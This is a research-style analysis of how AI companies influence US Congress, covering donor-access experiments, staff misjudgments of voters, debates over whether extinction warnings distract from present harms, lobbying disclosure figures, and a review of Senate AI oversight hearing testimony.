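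The experiment provides little evidence about what happened after the meetings. Only nine of the 191 members cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups. The donors in the experiment also came from a campaign group, not a company. The chief executive of a leading AI company can probably get a meeting without donating, so donations may matter more for start-ups, unions and charities that want legislators to hear about a risk. Donating would help rich people get meetings whether they worry about extinction or Chinese competition.

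### What staff believe about voters

Noisy politics can weaken business influence only if politicians know what voters think, and members of Congress rely on their staff to tell them. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) examines how much staff know about voters' opinions.

In August 2016, researchers surveyed congressional chiefs of staff and legislative directors, who usually advise members on policy. Only 9.6% responded, or 101 staffers from 91 offices. Each estimated what share of their member's constituents supported each of five policies: background checks on gun sales, limits on carbon dioxide, repeal of the Affordable Care Act, infrastructure spending and a higher minimum wage. The researchers compared these guesses with estimates of local opinion from large surveys.

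Staffers judged voters' views poorly on all five issues. About 91% underestimated support for background checks, and 78% underestimated support for carbon limits. Every Democratic staffer underestimated support for repealing the health care law, and nearly every Republican staffer overestimated it. Long-serving staffers were no more accurate than newer ones, and those working for members in close races were generally no more accurate than those working for members in safe seats. These were prominent issues, and Congress had considered bills on all of them within about a year. Staffers could easily misjudge voters' views on AI too, since Congress has less experience with it.

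The survey asked about support for policies, so it did not measure whether staff know which issues voters find important. The researchers' interviews with 18 of the staffers are more informative on this. Offices log every call, letter and email by subject, and staff review the subjects constituents have raised most at weekly meetings where the office sets its priorities. A company or campaign group that can generate letters therefore has a fairly direct way to make an issue more salient to an office.

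Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also asked staffers to imagine receiving letters about a bill, and randomly varied who had written them. Of the staffers who imagined letters from employees of a large local company, 62% considered them very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions. The figure was 34% for letters from ordinary constituents and 29% for letters from members of a nonprofit citizens' group.

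Those differences are large, but only 17 to 36 staffers saw each version, and the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance. Staffers were also not significantly more likely to say they would mention the employees' letters to the member. If the result holds up, it would help hospitals and retailers that use AI more than frontier developers in AI policy, because they have employees in nearly every district and frontier developers have employees in few.

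In another experiment, the researchers showed half the staffers a list of four kinds of people, such as a union representative, and asked how many had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had contributed to the member's campaign. Staffers did not have to say which ones they counted, so they could include the donor without embarrassment. The first half counted 2.84 on average and the second 3.30, which implies that about 45% of staffers counted the donor.

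The researchers take this as a sign that contributors influence how staff think about policy. But there were so few respondents that the 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to 98%. And even when a staffer learns something from a group that has donated, the donation may have made no difference.

Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and other mass-membership groups misjudged their constituents more. Most of the business groups in the survey took conservative positions, so the researchers could not separate the two influences. Staff who already misjudge their constituents may also seek out these groups.

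### The charge of distraction

Donations and letters can help anyone get a legislator to notice a risk. Critics of extinction warnings believe that the warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, and many of them suspect that AI companies intend this.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, accuses AI executives of making discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information seem minor by talking about future threats. The article, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, argues that this talk also suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. It contrasts the executives with tobacco companies, which asked for more research when evidence threatened them.

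Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union. The European Commission's 2021 documents on AI risk did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to water down much of the act.

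The speech is good evidence that the companies' language reached the top of the Commission, but much poorer evidence that it weakened the act. ChatGPT appeared between the 2021 documents and the 2023 speech, and it gave politicians new reasons both to fear AI and to want a European AI industry. Von der Leyen could have favoured lighter rules only because she wanted that industry. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives secretly agreed on a plan. He thinks it more likely that they saw how well the message worked and kept using it. He suggests that politicians and journalists probably found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias.

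Some legislators share the worry that extinction warnings crowd out other harms. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, including cyber attacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. The Lords also discussed catastrophe, which they still considered possible. A 2023 editorial in the scientific journal *Nature* went further and urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, objects to dismissing the risk in this way.

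*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms and finds problems with several of its steps. One version holds that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. The paper responds that ChatGPT's success more simply explains the investment and much of the talk of extinction, and that more investment would not necessarily distract anyone from present harms. It accepts that executives could distract legislators by resisting regulation while promoting self-regulation, and that a warning could distract if it was very abstract, dealt only with systems that do not yet exist and explicitly played down current harms.

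Governments responded differently to the warnings in 2023. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* describes how Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, played up the risk of extinction but kept to a light, business-friendly approach to regulation, much as the critics would expect. In the United States, President Biden's executive order covered both catastrophic and present risks, telling agencies to look into weapons development, synthetic media and algorithmic discrimination. A government can evidently take up the warnings without neglecting other harms, though the warnings may make neglect easier for a government that already wants to ignore those harms.

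### Bootleggers and Baptists

Other critics think the companies warn of catastrophe because they want regulation. The economist Bruce Yandle developed the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to explain why some rules have unlikely supporters. Baptists support restrictions on alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers support them because they profit from illegal sales. The Baptists provide an argument that politicians can repeat in public.

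In the libertarian magazine Reason, Yandle applies the theory to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who signed the extinction statement and called for the government to license AI. The moral appeal is the survival of humanity, and a licence could keep out competitors. Yandle compares Altman's proposal to the printing rights that Elizabeth I granted to try to control printing in sixteenth-century England.

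The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, explains that established firms can gain from such rules by "raising their rivals' costs". If a licence cost each developer $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on the licence, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. The large company may gain more from having fewer competitors than it pays in fees.

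In Kayser-Bril's account, executives want to avoid rules, while Yandle's theory suggests that Altman could profit from them. A company could want to avoid some rules and profit from others if, for example, it preferred a licence that few rivals could afford to a law that made it liable for discrimination. How it acts once legislators propose a rule should therefore reveal more about what it wants than its speeches do.

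OpenAI's conduct does not fit the simple version of Yandle's theory. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI lobbied the European Union not to classify GPT as "high risk", which would have brought strict legal duties. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* observes that Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but fifteen months later was lobbying against what the institute considers a minor safety provision. A company that wanted costly rules for everyone would have had less reason to resist these, though it might still oppose rules it had not helped to design.

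Much of the AI industry never issued extinction warnings. Lawfare's *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* describes large technology companies and investors who play down both present and speculative harms and warn that safety rules would hand the lead to China. One executive wanted no regulation until there was "some meaningful harm that is actually happening, not imaginary scenarios". Extinction warnings are an obstacle for these firms, so Kayser-Bril's title is too broad when it attributes the strategy to the whole AI industry.

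Defenders of the executives who warn of extinction reply that the warnings are sincere. Altman wrote in a blog post in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Leading AI scientists signed the 2023 statement as well. Even the R Street Institute accepts that bootlegger-and-Baptist alliances "need not be cynical", since industry members may share the campaigners' concerns.

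The defenders can add that the warnings have hurt the companies politically. They gave legislators a reason to restrict the companies' main product, put the companies at odds with investors who wanted no new rules, and gave critics a quotation to use whenever a company opposes a bill, as the AI Now Institute does with Altman's testimony. This is a reasonable argument against the idea that the warnings were an easy trick. It is harder to say whether the companies lost on balance, because a product that might end the world also sounds very powerful, which could attract customers and investors.

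### A test on the public

Extinction warnings could crowd out other harms by making people less concerned about those harms, or by leaving people less time for them even if they stay concerned. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first possibility with the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short opening text. Others read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone or political slant.

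Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table gives the main effects of the existential headlines compared with the control group. The *p*-values are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested, and an adjusted value below 0.05 is the usual standard for a reliable effect.

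| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
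| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the first study, the headlines even strengthened the belief that AI could cause immediate harm. In every group of the third study, participants thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

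One result does point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential threats expected immediate harms to have less impact, though the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce it. The unweighted average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, so the effect, if real, is probably small.

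Participants answered right after reading five headlines, whereas the critics are concerned about years of news coverage, so the experiments could have missed a slow effect. Because the control group read nothing, some of the increases may come from reading any alarming news about AI. The experiments are still the best evidence on whether warnings make people care less about present harms, and they suggest that the warnings mostly do not.

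### From public concern to hearing time

Participants in these experiments can rate every risk highly, but a committee cannot hold hearings on all of them, so it may spend less time on harms its members still care about.

Suppose a committee plans twelve hearings on AI and divides them in proportion to its members' concern. Members rate their concern about job loss at 8 and about catastrophe at 4, so the committee schedules eight hearings on job loss and four on catastrophe. Then an executive's testimony raises their concern about catastrophe to 8, while their concern about job loss stays at 8, roughly the pattern Hoes and Gilardi found. The committee now schedules six hearings on each, so job loss gets two fewer even though no member cares any less about it. To keep eight hearings on job loss, the committee would have to hold sixteen in total.

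Committees sometimes expand the total time they give to AI. In 2023, the year of the extinction statement, Congress heard from roughly seven times as many witnesses on AI as the year before. Attention to catastrophe could therefore grow without reducing attention to jobs or discrimination, and the extra time may have come from hearings on subjects other than AI. By 2025 the number of witnesses had fallen somewhat. If the total has stopped growing, competition between AI risks is likely to be stronger now than in 2023.

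Unlike the public, legislators also hear warnings from people who can later offer them a draft bill. Hall and Deardorff's model shows how such help can draw staff time towards one risk without changing the legislator's priorities. A senator who has sponsored a bill on catastrophic risk can also tell voters that it deals with the dangers of AI, and so has less to gain from sponsoring another on discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the idea that extinction warnings distract individuals from other harms, but leave open how the warnings affect institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

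It is therefore plausible that extinction warnings reduce legislators' attention to other harms, but also plausible that they increase it. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had called for a pause in developing powerful AI, said around the time of Britain's 2023 AI summit that people worried about extinction had realized they must support those who warn of immediate harms, "to get them as allies". If the two camps work together, a warning about catastrophe could lead a committee to take up AI and write a bill that also covers discrimination.

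Surveys of legislators, such as the one in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025), can record what legislators think about AI but not which hearings they would have held without the extinction warnings. A better test would adapt the 2021 emails by sending some offices a warning about extinction and others a neutral note about AI, then inviting all of them to briefings on job loss and discrimination. If the warned offices attended at a lower rate, the warning would have crowded out other harms among people who help set the agenda. To test whether it matters that a company sends the warning, researchers would also need an AI company willing to sign half of the emails.

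## What lobbying disclosures show and leave out

American law makes companies report some of their lobbying. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, organisations that lobby the federal government must register and file a public report every quarter. Journalists and campaign groups use these reports to count AI lobbyists and add up what AI companies spend, but it is much harder to tell from the reports which risks the lobbyists talked about.

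### How a lobbying report works

The law counts people as lobbyists if they contact officials more than once for a client and lobbying makes up at least 20% of their work for that client over three months. A chief executive who spends two days a month lobbying senators therefore does not count as a lobbyist. A company that employs a lobbyist must register once its lobbying costs pass $16,000 a quarter. An outside lobbying firm must register separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter, as The Vogel Group, a consultancy, did for Nvidia.

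Nvidia reports its own lobbying expenses, and each lobbying firm it hires reports the income it received from Nvidia. Nvidia's total should already include those fees, so anyone who adds the firms' reported income to it may count the same money twice.

Companies can also choose which definition of lobbying to use when they report their spending. Nvidia reported $1.29 million for the first quarter of 2026 under the tax code's definition, which covers state lobbying and appeals to the general public. The Lobbying Disclosure Act's definition excludes both, so two companies that did identical work could report different totals.

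Filers choose from a list of broad issue codes, such as taxes, trade and health, but there is no code for AI. Under each code they describe the "specific issues" in their own words, name the lobbyists who worked on them, and list the chambers of Congress and the agencies they contacted. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) used this information to report that Anthropic's lobbyists had met lawmakers in both chambers and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury.

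Filers do not have to identify the members of Congress they met, the position they took or the arguments they used. According to *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) by Issue One, which campaigns against money in politics, Meta tried to add language to the Kids Online Safety Act that would have protected the industry from lawsuits over child safety. Meta and a parents' group that wanted a tougher version could both satisfy the disclosure rules by naming the bill.

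The rules also require companies to disclose little about how intensively they lobby. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* describes Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, speaking several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. On the quarterly form, Nvidia would only have to list the Commerce Department as an agency it contacted.

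Advertising, public relations and research grants can affect which risks legislators hear about, but the lobbying disclosure form has no place to describe them. The form also doesn't cover election spending. AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). In a resolution published by the investor coalition ICCR, some Nvidia shareholders ask the company to disclose more about its state lobbying and its payments to trade associations. State lobbying is important because states have passed most AI laws.

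### What the companies spend

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reviewed the latest reports in October 2026. Its *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the third quarter, up 23% from the second quarter and 61% from a year earlier. Those percentages imply spending of about $6.1 million in the second quarter and $4.7 million in the third quarter of 2025.

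Other counts are lower. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) cites CNBC's second-quarter figures of $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI, a total of $4.42 million. Issue One reports the same three figures. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë, reports a total of nearly $6 million for the third quarter of 2026.

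Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent at most about $4.1 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) gives $1.9 million for Nvidia and just over $1 million for Anthropic, while the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives $1.18 million for Anthropic. OpenAI must have spent less than $1.02 million, because that amount was a company record when OpenAI reported it in early 2026.

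| Quarter | POGO's total | Other counts | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $4.7 million (implied) | At most $4.1 million | At least $0.6 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.1 million (implied) | $4.42 million | $1.7 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $7.5 million | Nearly $6 million | About $1.5 million |

The most likely explanation is that POGO added the income that outside firms reported, while the others used only the companies' own reports. If so, POGO's totals may count some money twice. Either way, spending grew quickly between the second and third quarters of 2026, by about a third on the lower counts and by 23% on POGO's.

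Journalists also disagree about how much individual companies spend on lobbying. CBS News put Nvidia's lobbying push at about $10 million. In *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, Pritchard (2026) found that the company's own team had reported $4.97 million for 2025. Pritchard could not trace $3.7 million of the CBS total in the filings.

The largest technology companies still spend far more than the AI specialists. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together on the lower count. But Meta's spending has barely changed in a year, while Fortune (2026) reports that between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's rose from $360,000 to $1.56 million and OpenAI's from $560,000 to $1.02 million. The "Magnificent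 Seven" technology companies, which include Nvidia, spent $21.25 million in the second quarter of 2026, almost the same as in the first.

Even these companies' lobbying totals vary by source. For the second quarter, Axios reported $3.57 million for Google, while Issue One reported $5.3 million for its parent company, Alphabet. Separate lobbying by Alphabet's other businesses, such as the robotaxi company Waymo, may account for some of the difference.

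These sums cover everything each company lobbies on. Meta's total includes work on privacy, encryption and trade, so Meta does not necessarily spend more than Anthropic on AI.

### Counting AI lobbyists

Counting lobbyists avoids the problem of dividing spending by issue. In a study for Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady searched five years of House filings for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found 1,332 lobbyists who reported working on these subjects in 2022 and 3,570 in 2025, when they made up 26% of all federal lobbyists. The number of clients rose from just over 300 to more than 1,000.

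This total counts a lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year of work on taxes the same as one who worked only on AI. The search also missed people. A lobbyist who wrote only "energy infrastructure" in a report may have spent the whole quarter on data centres, and the consultants who argue for data centres before electricity regulators may not appear in lobbying reports.

Many clients share lobbyists, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. There were 6,110 pairings in 2025, and the client was a company or trade group in 82% of them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Only about 30% of the corporate pairings involved software and services companies. Hospitals, banks, arms manufacturers and film studios also lobby on AI, so a legislator who often hears from businesses about AI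 may hear very little about the dangers of frontier models.

### Reading one filing

Cain Hillier, in *Feeling the Elephant* (2026), tried to sort AI lobbying reports by subject but could not classify many of them. One came from West Front Strategies, a Washington firm that Microsoft paid $60,000 in the last quarter of 2024. The firm assigned three lobbyists, all lawyers. One had worked for Democrats in Congress, including Senator Amy Klobuchar, and another had spent eight years working for the Republican leader Mitch McConnell.

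The main issue field lists "emerging technologies; artificial intelligence; cloud computing; supply chain security", followed by Section 230 (the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post), privacy, and proposals on government surveillance and data collection. Two further sections cover antitrust policy and a pair of patent bills.

A reader can infer that Microsoft wanted contacts in both parties and that its lobbyists raised AI among other subjects. Supply chain security may refer to China. The lobbyists may have discussed Section 230 in relation to chatbots and children, or only in relation to social media. "Artificial intelligence" could cover every risk that legislators worry about, or none if the lobbyists talked only about research funding. The patent bills are the clearest part of the filing because the firm named them, although it did not have to state whether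 Microsoft supported or opposed them.

The $60,000 is no easier to interpret. To rank issues, congress.wiki, a website that tracks lobbying, divides the money in each filing evenly among the issues listed there. West Front's filing has three sections, so the one that includes AI gets $20,000. That section covers seven subjects, and an even split among them leaves less than $3,000 for AI itself. A researcher who counted the whole filing as AI lobbying would report $60,000, over twenty times as much.

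Searching thousands of filings for keywords produces false matches. When Hillier searched for lobbying on preemption, a federal rule that would override state AI laws, nearly all the matching filings were irrelevant. Preemption became a prominent AI issue only in mid-2025, and the earlier filings were mostly about financial institutions. Requiring "AI" and "preemption" in the same filing would not fully solve this, since a bank might list both for unrelated reasons. "Safety" is also ambiguous, because technology companies use it both for protecting children from harmful content and for preventing AI systems from acting against their developers' intentions.

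### The subjects companies list

Filings are more informative when compared across many companies. The table combines subjects that Axios picked out of reports for the first half of 2026, in coverage including *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The last column is an inference about which risks each list might concern.

| Company | Some of the subjects it reported | Risks these might concern |
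|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI safety standards, export controls, cybersecurity, military procurement, energy infrastructure, AI in health care | Catastrophe, China, power supply |
| OpenAI | Copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure, privacy | Cyber attacks, power supply |
| Meta | Children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy infrastructure, workforce training | Harm to children, power supply, job loss |
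| Google | Children's online safety, copyright, chips, workforce training | Harm to children, China, job loss |
| Microsoft | Children's online safety, AI in education, trade, patents, copyright | Harm to children |
| Nvidia and AMD | Export controls | China |

Companies bring different concerns to Congress. Anthropic lists safety standards, consistent with its public statements, while the chipmakers lobby on the rule that most directly limits their sales. Job loss appears only as workforce training, a remedy that costs the companies little if the public pays for it. Discrimination is not listed by name, though it could easily come up in a meeting about AI in health care.

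The table may include risks that companies would prefer Congress to ignore. Meta, for example, lists children's safety, but both parties often criticize the company for failing to protect children, so its lobbyists would have to discuss the subject even if Meta wanted to avoid it.

### Safety groups and their funders

Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients also lobby, and they accounted for 18% of the pairings between lobbyists and clients in Tanglis and O'Grady's data. Groups concerned with catastrophic risk make up an unknown part of that 18%. Copyright owners lobby hard against the AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government.

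Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, New York Post). That is more than eleven times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

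Earle accuses Anthropic of helping to "seed a growing AI panic in Congress" and reports that some lawmakers suspect it of using safety to shut out competitors. This fits Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists, in which businesses that stand to profit from a regulation and advocates with moral reasons for it both support it, except that Anthropic also helps fund the advocates.

The donations are good evidence that Anthropic wants Congress to regulate AI and will pay to promote the idea, but weak evidence that its money caused the worry in Congress, since voters, journalists and some AI researchers were warning about AI at the same time. Its lobbying total is even weaker evidence of that. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to take models offline and negotiate to restore them, so some of its record spending that quarter probably went toward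 defending its business.

It can be hard to find out who pays for advocacy on either side of the debate over AI rules. Hillier (2026) explains in *Capitol Hill Climbing* that nonprofits classed as "social welfare" organisations, such as Public First Action, can lobby without disclosing their donors. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI rules, has a "public education" arm called Build American AI. The committee's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Philanthropists also do not have to file lobbying reports when they fund research on a risk or fellowships that place experts in congressional offices.

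Safety groups' share of lobbying spending may understate their influence. Microsoft paid only $60,000 for a quarter's work by three well-connected lobbyists, which a well-funded charity could afford. If Hall and Deardorff are right that lobbyists mostly help sympathetic legislators do their work, one expert with a finished bill on catastrophic risk could take up more of an office's time than a trade association that mentions AI among twenty other subjects. Companies, however, can afford to send lobbyists to every office on every bill.

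### Spending and attention

The number of AI lobbyists stayed near 1,300 from 2020 to 2022, then jumped to 2,210 in 2023, the same year the number of witnesses at AI hearings rose sharply. If lobbyists had put AI on Congress's agenda, their numbers should have risen before its interest did. ChatGPT's arrival in late 2022 is a simpler explanation for both increases.

From 2023 to 2025, the number of AI lobbyists grew by 62%, while the number of hearing witnesses fell by 22%. More lobbying evidently did not guarantee more hearings, but it may still have had an effect, because some lobbyists may have wanted fewer hearings. Issue One reports that the White House intervened to spare the heads of Meta and Alphabet from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July 2026. A lobbying report would not show whether either company had asked for this.

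Spending totals mostly measure how much companies focus on Washington. Companies spend more when they want to promote a subject, when they want to keep it off the agenda, and when the government threatens them. The totals can show that a company was active in a given quarter and had the means to reach many offices, but not which of these motives it had or whether any legislator's priorities changed.

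When filings name a bill, researchers could check whether companies first reported lobbying on it before or after a committee scheduled a hearing. Companies that first reported lobbying afterwards were probably reacting to the committee's agenda. Those that reported it earlier may have helped set the agenda, but they may also have known that a hearing was coming, since good lobbyists tend to hear about hearings early.

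## What congressional testimony shows

Lobbying reports give little more than a list of subjects, but hearing transcripts record what company executives told legislators and what the legislators asked them. The transcripts show which risks each side raised, and sometimes who raised them first. Testimony is still awkward evidence of companies' influence, because executives can testify only if a committee invites them.

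### How a committee chooses witnesses

The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) describes how Senate committees choose witnesses. Committee staff look for possible witnesses and often interview them before the committee invites anyone, so they tend to know roughly what each will say. The chair then usually sends witnesses a letter stating the hearing's purpose and subject. Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but they may invite only people who hold one view. The minority party has a right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of hearings. It seldom invokes that right formally, and members of the two parties usually agree on a witness list.

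A panel of executives may therefore reflect the chair's wishes at least as much as the industry's. The chair may need the executives' technical knowledge or hope to embarrass them, as senators did with Goldman Sachs in 2010. The chair may also want publicity, and the Congressional Research Service notes that committees sometimes use celebrity witnesses to attract press coverage. Sam Altman of OpenAI is now a celebrity. His first appearance before Congress, in May 2023, drew widespread coverage and made him known around the world, according to Fortune (2025).

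Members also use hearings for purposes largely unrelated to learning about AI. On 8 May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The only witnesses were Altman, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which runs data centres for AI developers. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) shows 22 senators taking part. Several promoted their own bills, and Amy Klobuchar asked both Smith and Altman to look at one on deepfakes.

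Other senators wanted investment in their states. Eric Schmitt told Altman that more investment in St. Louis would be great, John Curtis asked what made a state like Utah attractive for data centres, and Dan Sullivan offered Alaska's gas, land, water and cold weather. These public exchanges are an example of structural power, because senators who hope a company will build in their states have a reason to treat it gently.

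### Who informs Congress

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2022) covers 74,082 committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018, an average of about ten witnesses per hearing. The AI hearings described below had only three or four each, so each invitation mattered more.

Ban and colleagues show that some kinds of witnesses provide more analytical information than others. Unlike a personal story or a statement of support, such information helps a member work out what a policy would do. The researchers relate a committee's choice of witnesses to what it wants from the hearing, its relations with the executive branch, and how much expertise Congress itself has. *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?*, Mclaren's summary of their article, singles out partisan incentives as the most important influence. Ban and colleagues develop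 that point in a book, *Hearings on the Hill*, arguing that partisanship and close competition for control of government shape the information legislators collect.

Both findings matter for AI. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, so a committee that wants to know what a new model can do may have to ask the company that built it. And if members want testimony that helps their party, a chair will look for executives who share the chair's view of regulation. Companies disagree enough that chairs who favour light regulation and chairs who want strict rules can both find some.

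The data end too early to test this on AI. Even the later version described in *Scientists in Congress* (Ban, Park and You) stops in 2022, just before the number of witnesses at AI hearings jumped. Finding out what the later witnesses told Congress requires reading the transcripts.

### Six hearings on AI oversight

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Democrats had the majority, and Senator Richard Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee. Twenty-one people testified, and the recordings run about 15 hours.

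Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then looked for recurring ideas about AI, marking passages mostly about three lines long. To interpret the testimony, Leach drew on Lukes's argument that power can shape what other people want, and on Langdon Winner's writing about a tomato-harvesting machine that University of California researchers developed in the 1950s. An estimated 32,000 jobs disappeared as the machine spread, but many people saw the workers' objections as opposition to progress. Leach suspected that similar beliefs about technology were protecting AI companies.

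Leach's figures for industry witnesses are inconsistent. Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and counts ten of sixteen as industry, but 21 people testified. The appendix lists every witness with a category, so readers can recount them.

| Hearing | Technology industry | Partly technology industry | Formerly technology industry | Others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
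| Rules for AI | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Principles for regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Legislating on AI | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The future of journalism | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Election deepfakes | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Insiders' perspectives | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **8** | **3** | **2** | **8** |

Technology companies supplied 8 of the 21 witnesses, or 38%. Counting the three others whom Leach places partly in the industry raises the share to 52%. The first five hearings had ten such witnesses out of 17, so "ten of sixteen" may be an error left over from an earlier draft.

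Even these figures overstate how united the industry was. The three part-industry witnesses include Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who had signed a letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Of the eight company witnesses, only Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic ran frontier developers. Three ran small companies that sold deepfake detection tools and stood to gain if senators worried more about deepfakes.

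### Three shared ideas

Leach found that company witnesses often expressed three ideas that senators took up. The first is that AI will bring enormous benefits. The second is that its development is inevitable, so Congress cannot realistically slow it. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies advance the country's values and interests.

The clearest example concerns AI's benefits. At the first hearing, in May 2023, Altman said OpenAI hoped to build tools that could one day help with problems such as climate change and curing cancer. He added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second hearing, in July, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", along with screening X-rays and developing technology that could help stop climate change, without repeating Altman's caveat.

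This is good evidence that a senator spoke more confidently than an executive had, but weaker evidence that he got the idea from the executive, since many people outside the hearings were also saying that AI might cure cancer. Blumenthal also said of the benefits that "we haven't really talked about them much". If he was right, the hearing had mostly been about risks, and talk of benefits had not displaced them.

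In some of Leach's other examples, the legislator spoke before the industry witness, which is the wrong order for industry influence. William Dally of Nvidia said the AI "genie" was already out of the bottle, and Leach presents Senator Cory Booker as using the same metaphor. But Booker used it at the first hearing, four months before Dally spoke at the third, in September 2023.

Senator Chris Coons also worried at the first hearing that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party. Leach describes senators as taking up such ideas after industry representatives had presented them. But two of the executives quoted on rivalry with other countries, Dally and Rijul Gupta of Deep Media, testified only at later hearings. Coons and Booker may have heard these ideas from executives elsewhere, but they did not learn them from Dally's or Gupta's testimony.

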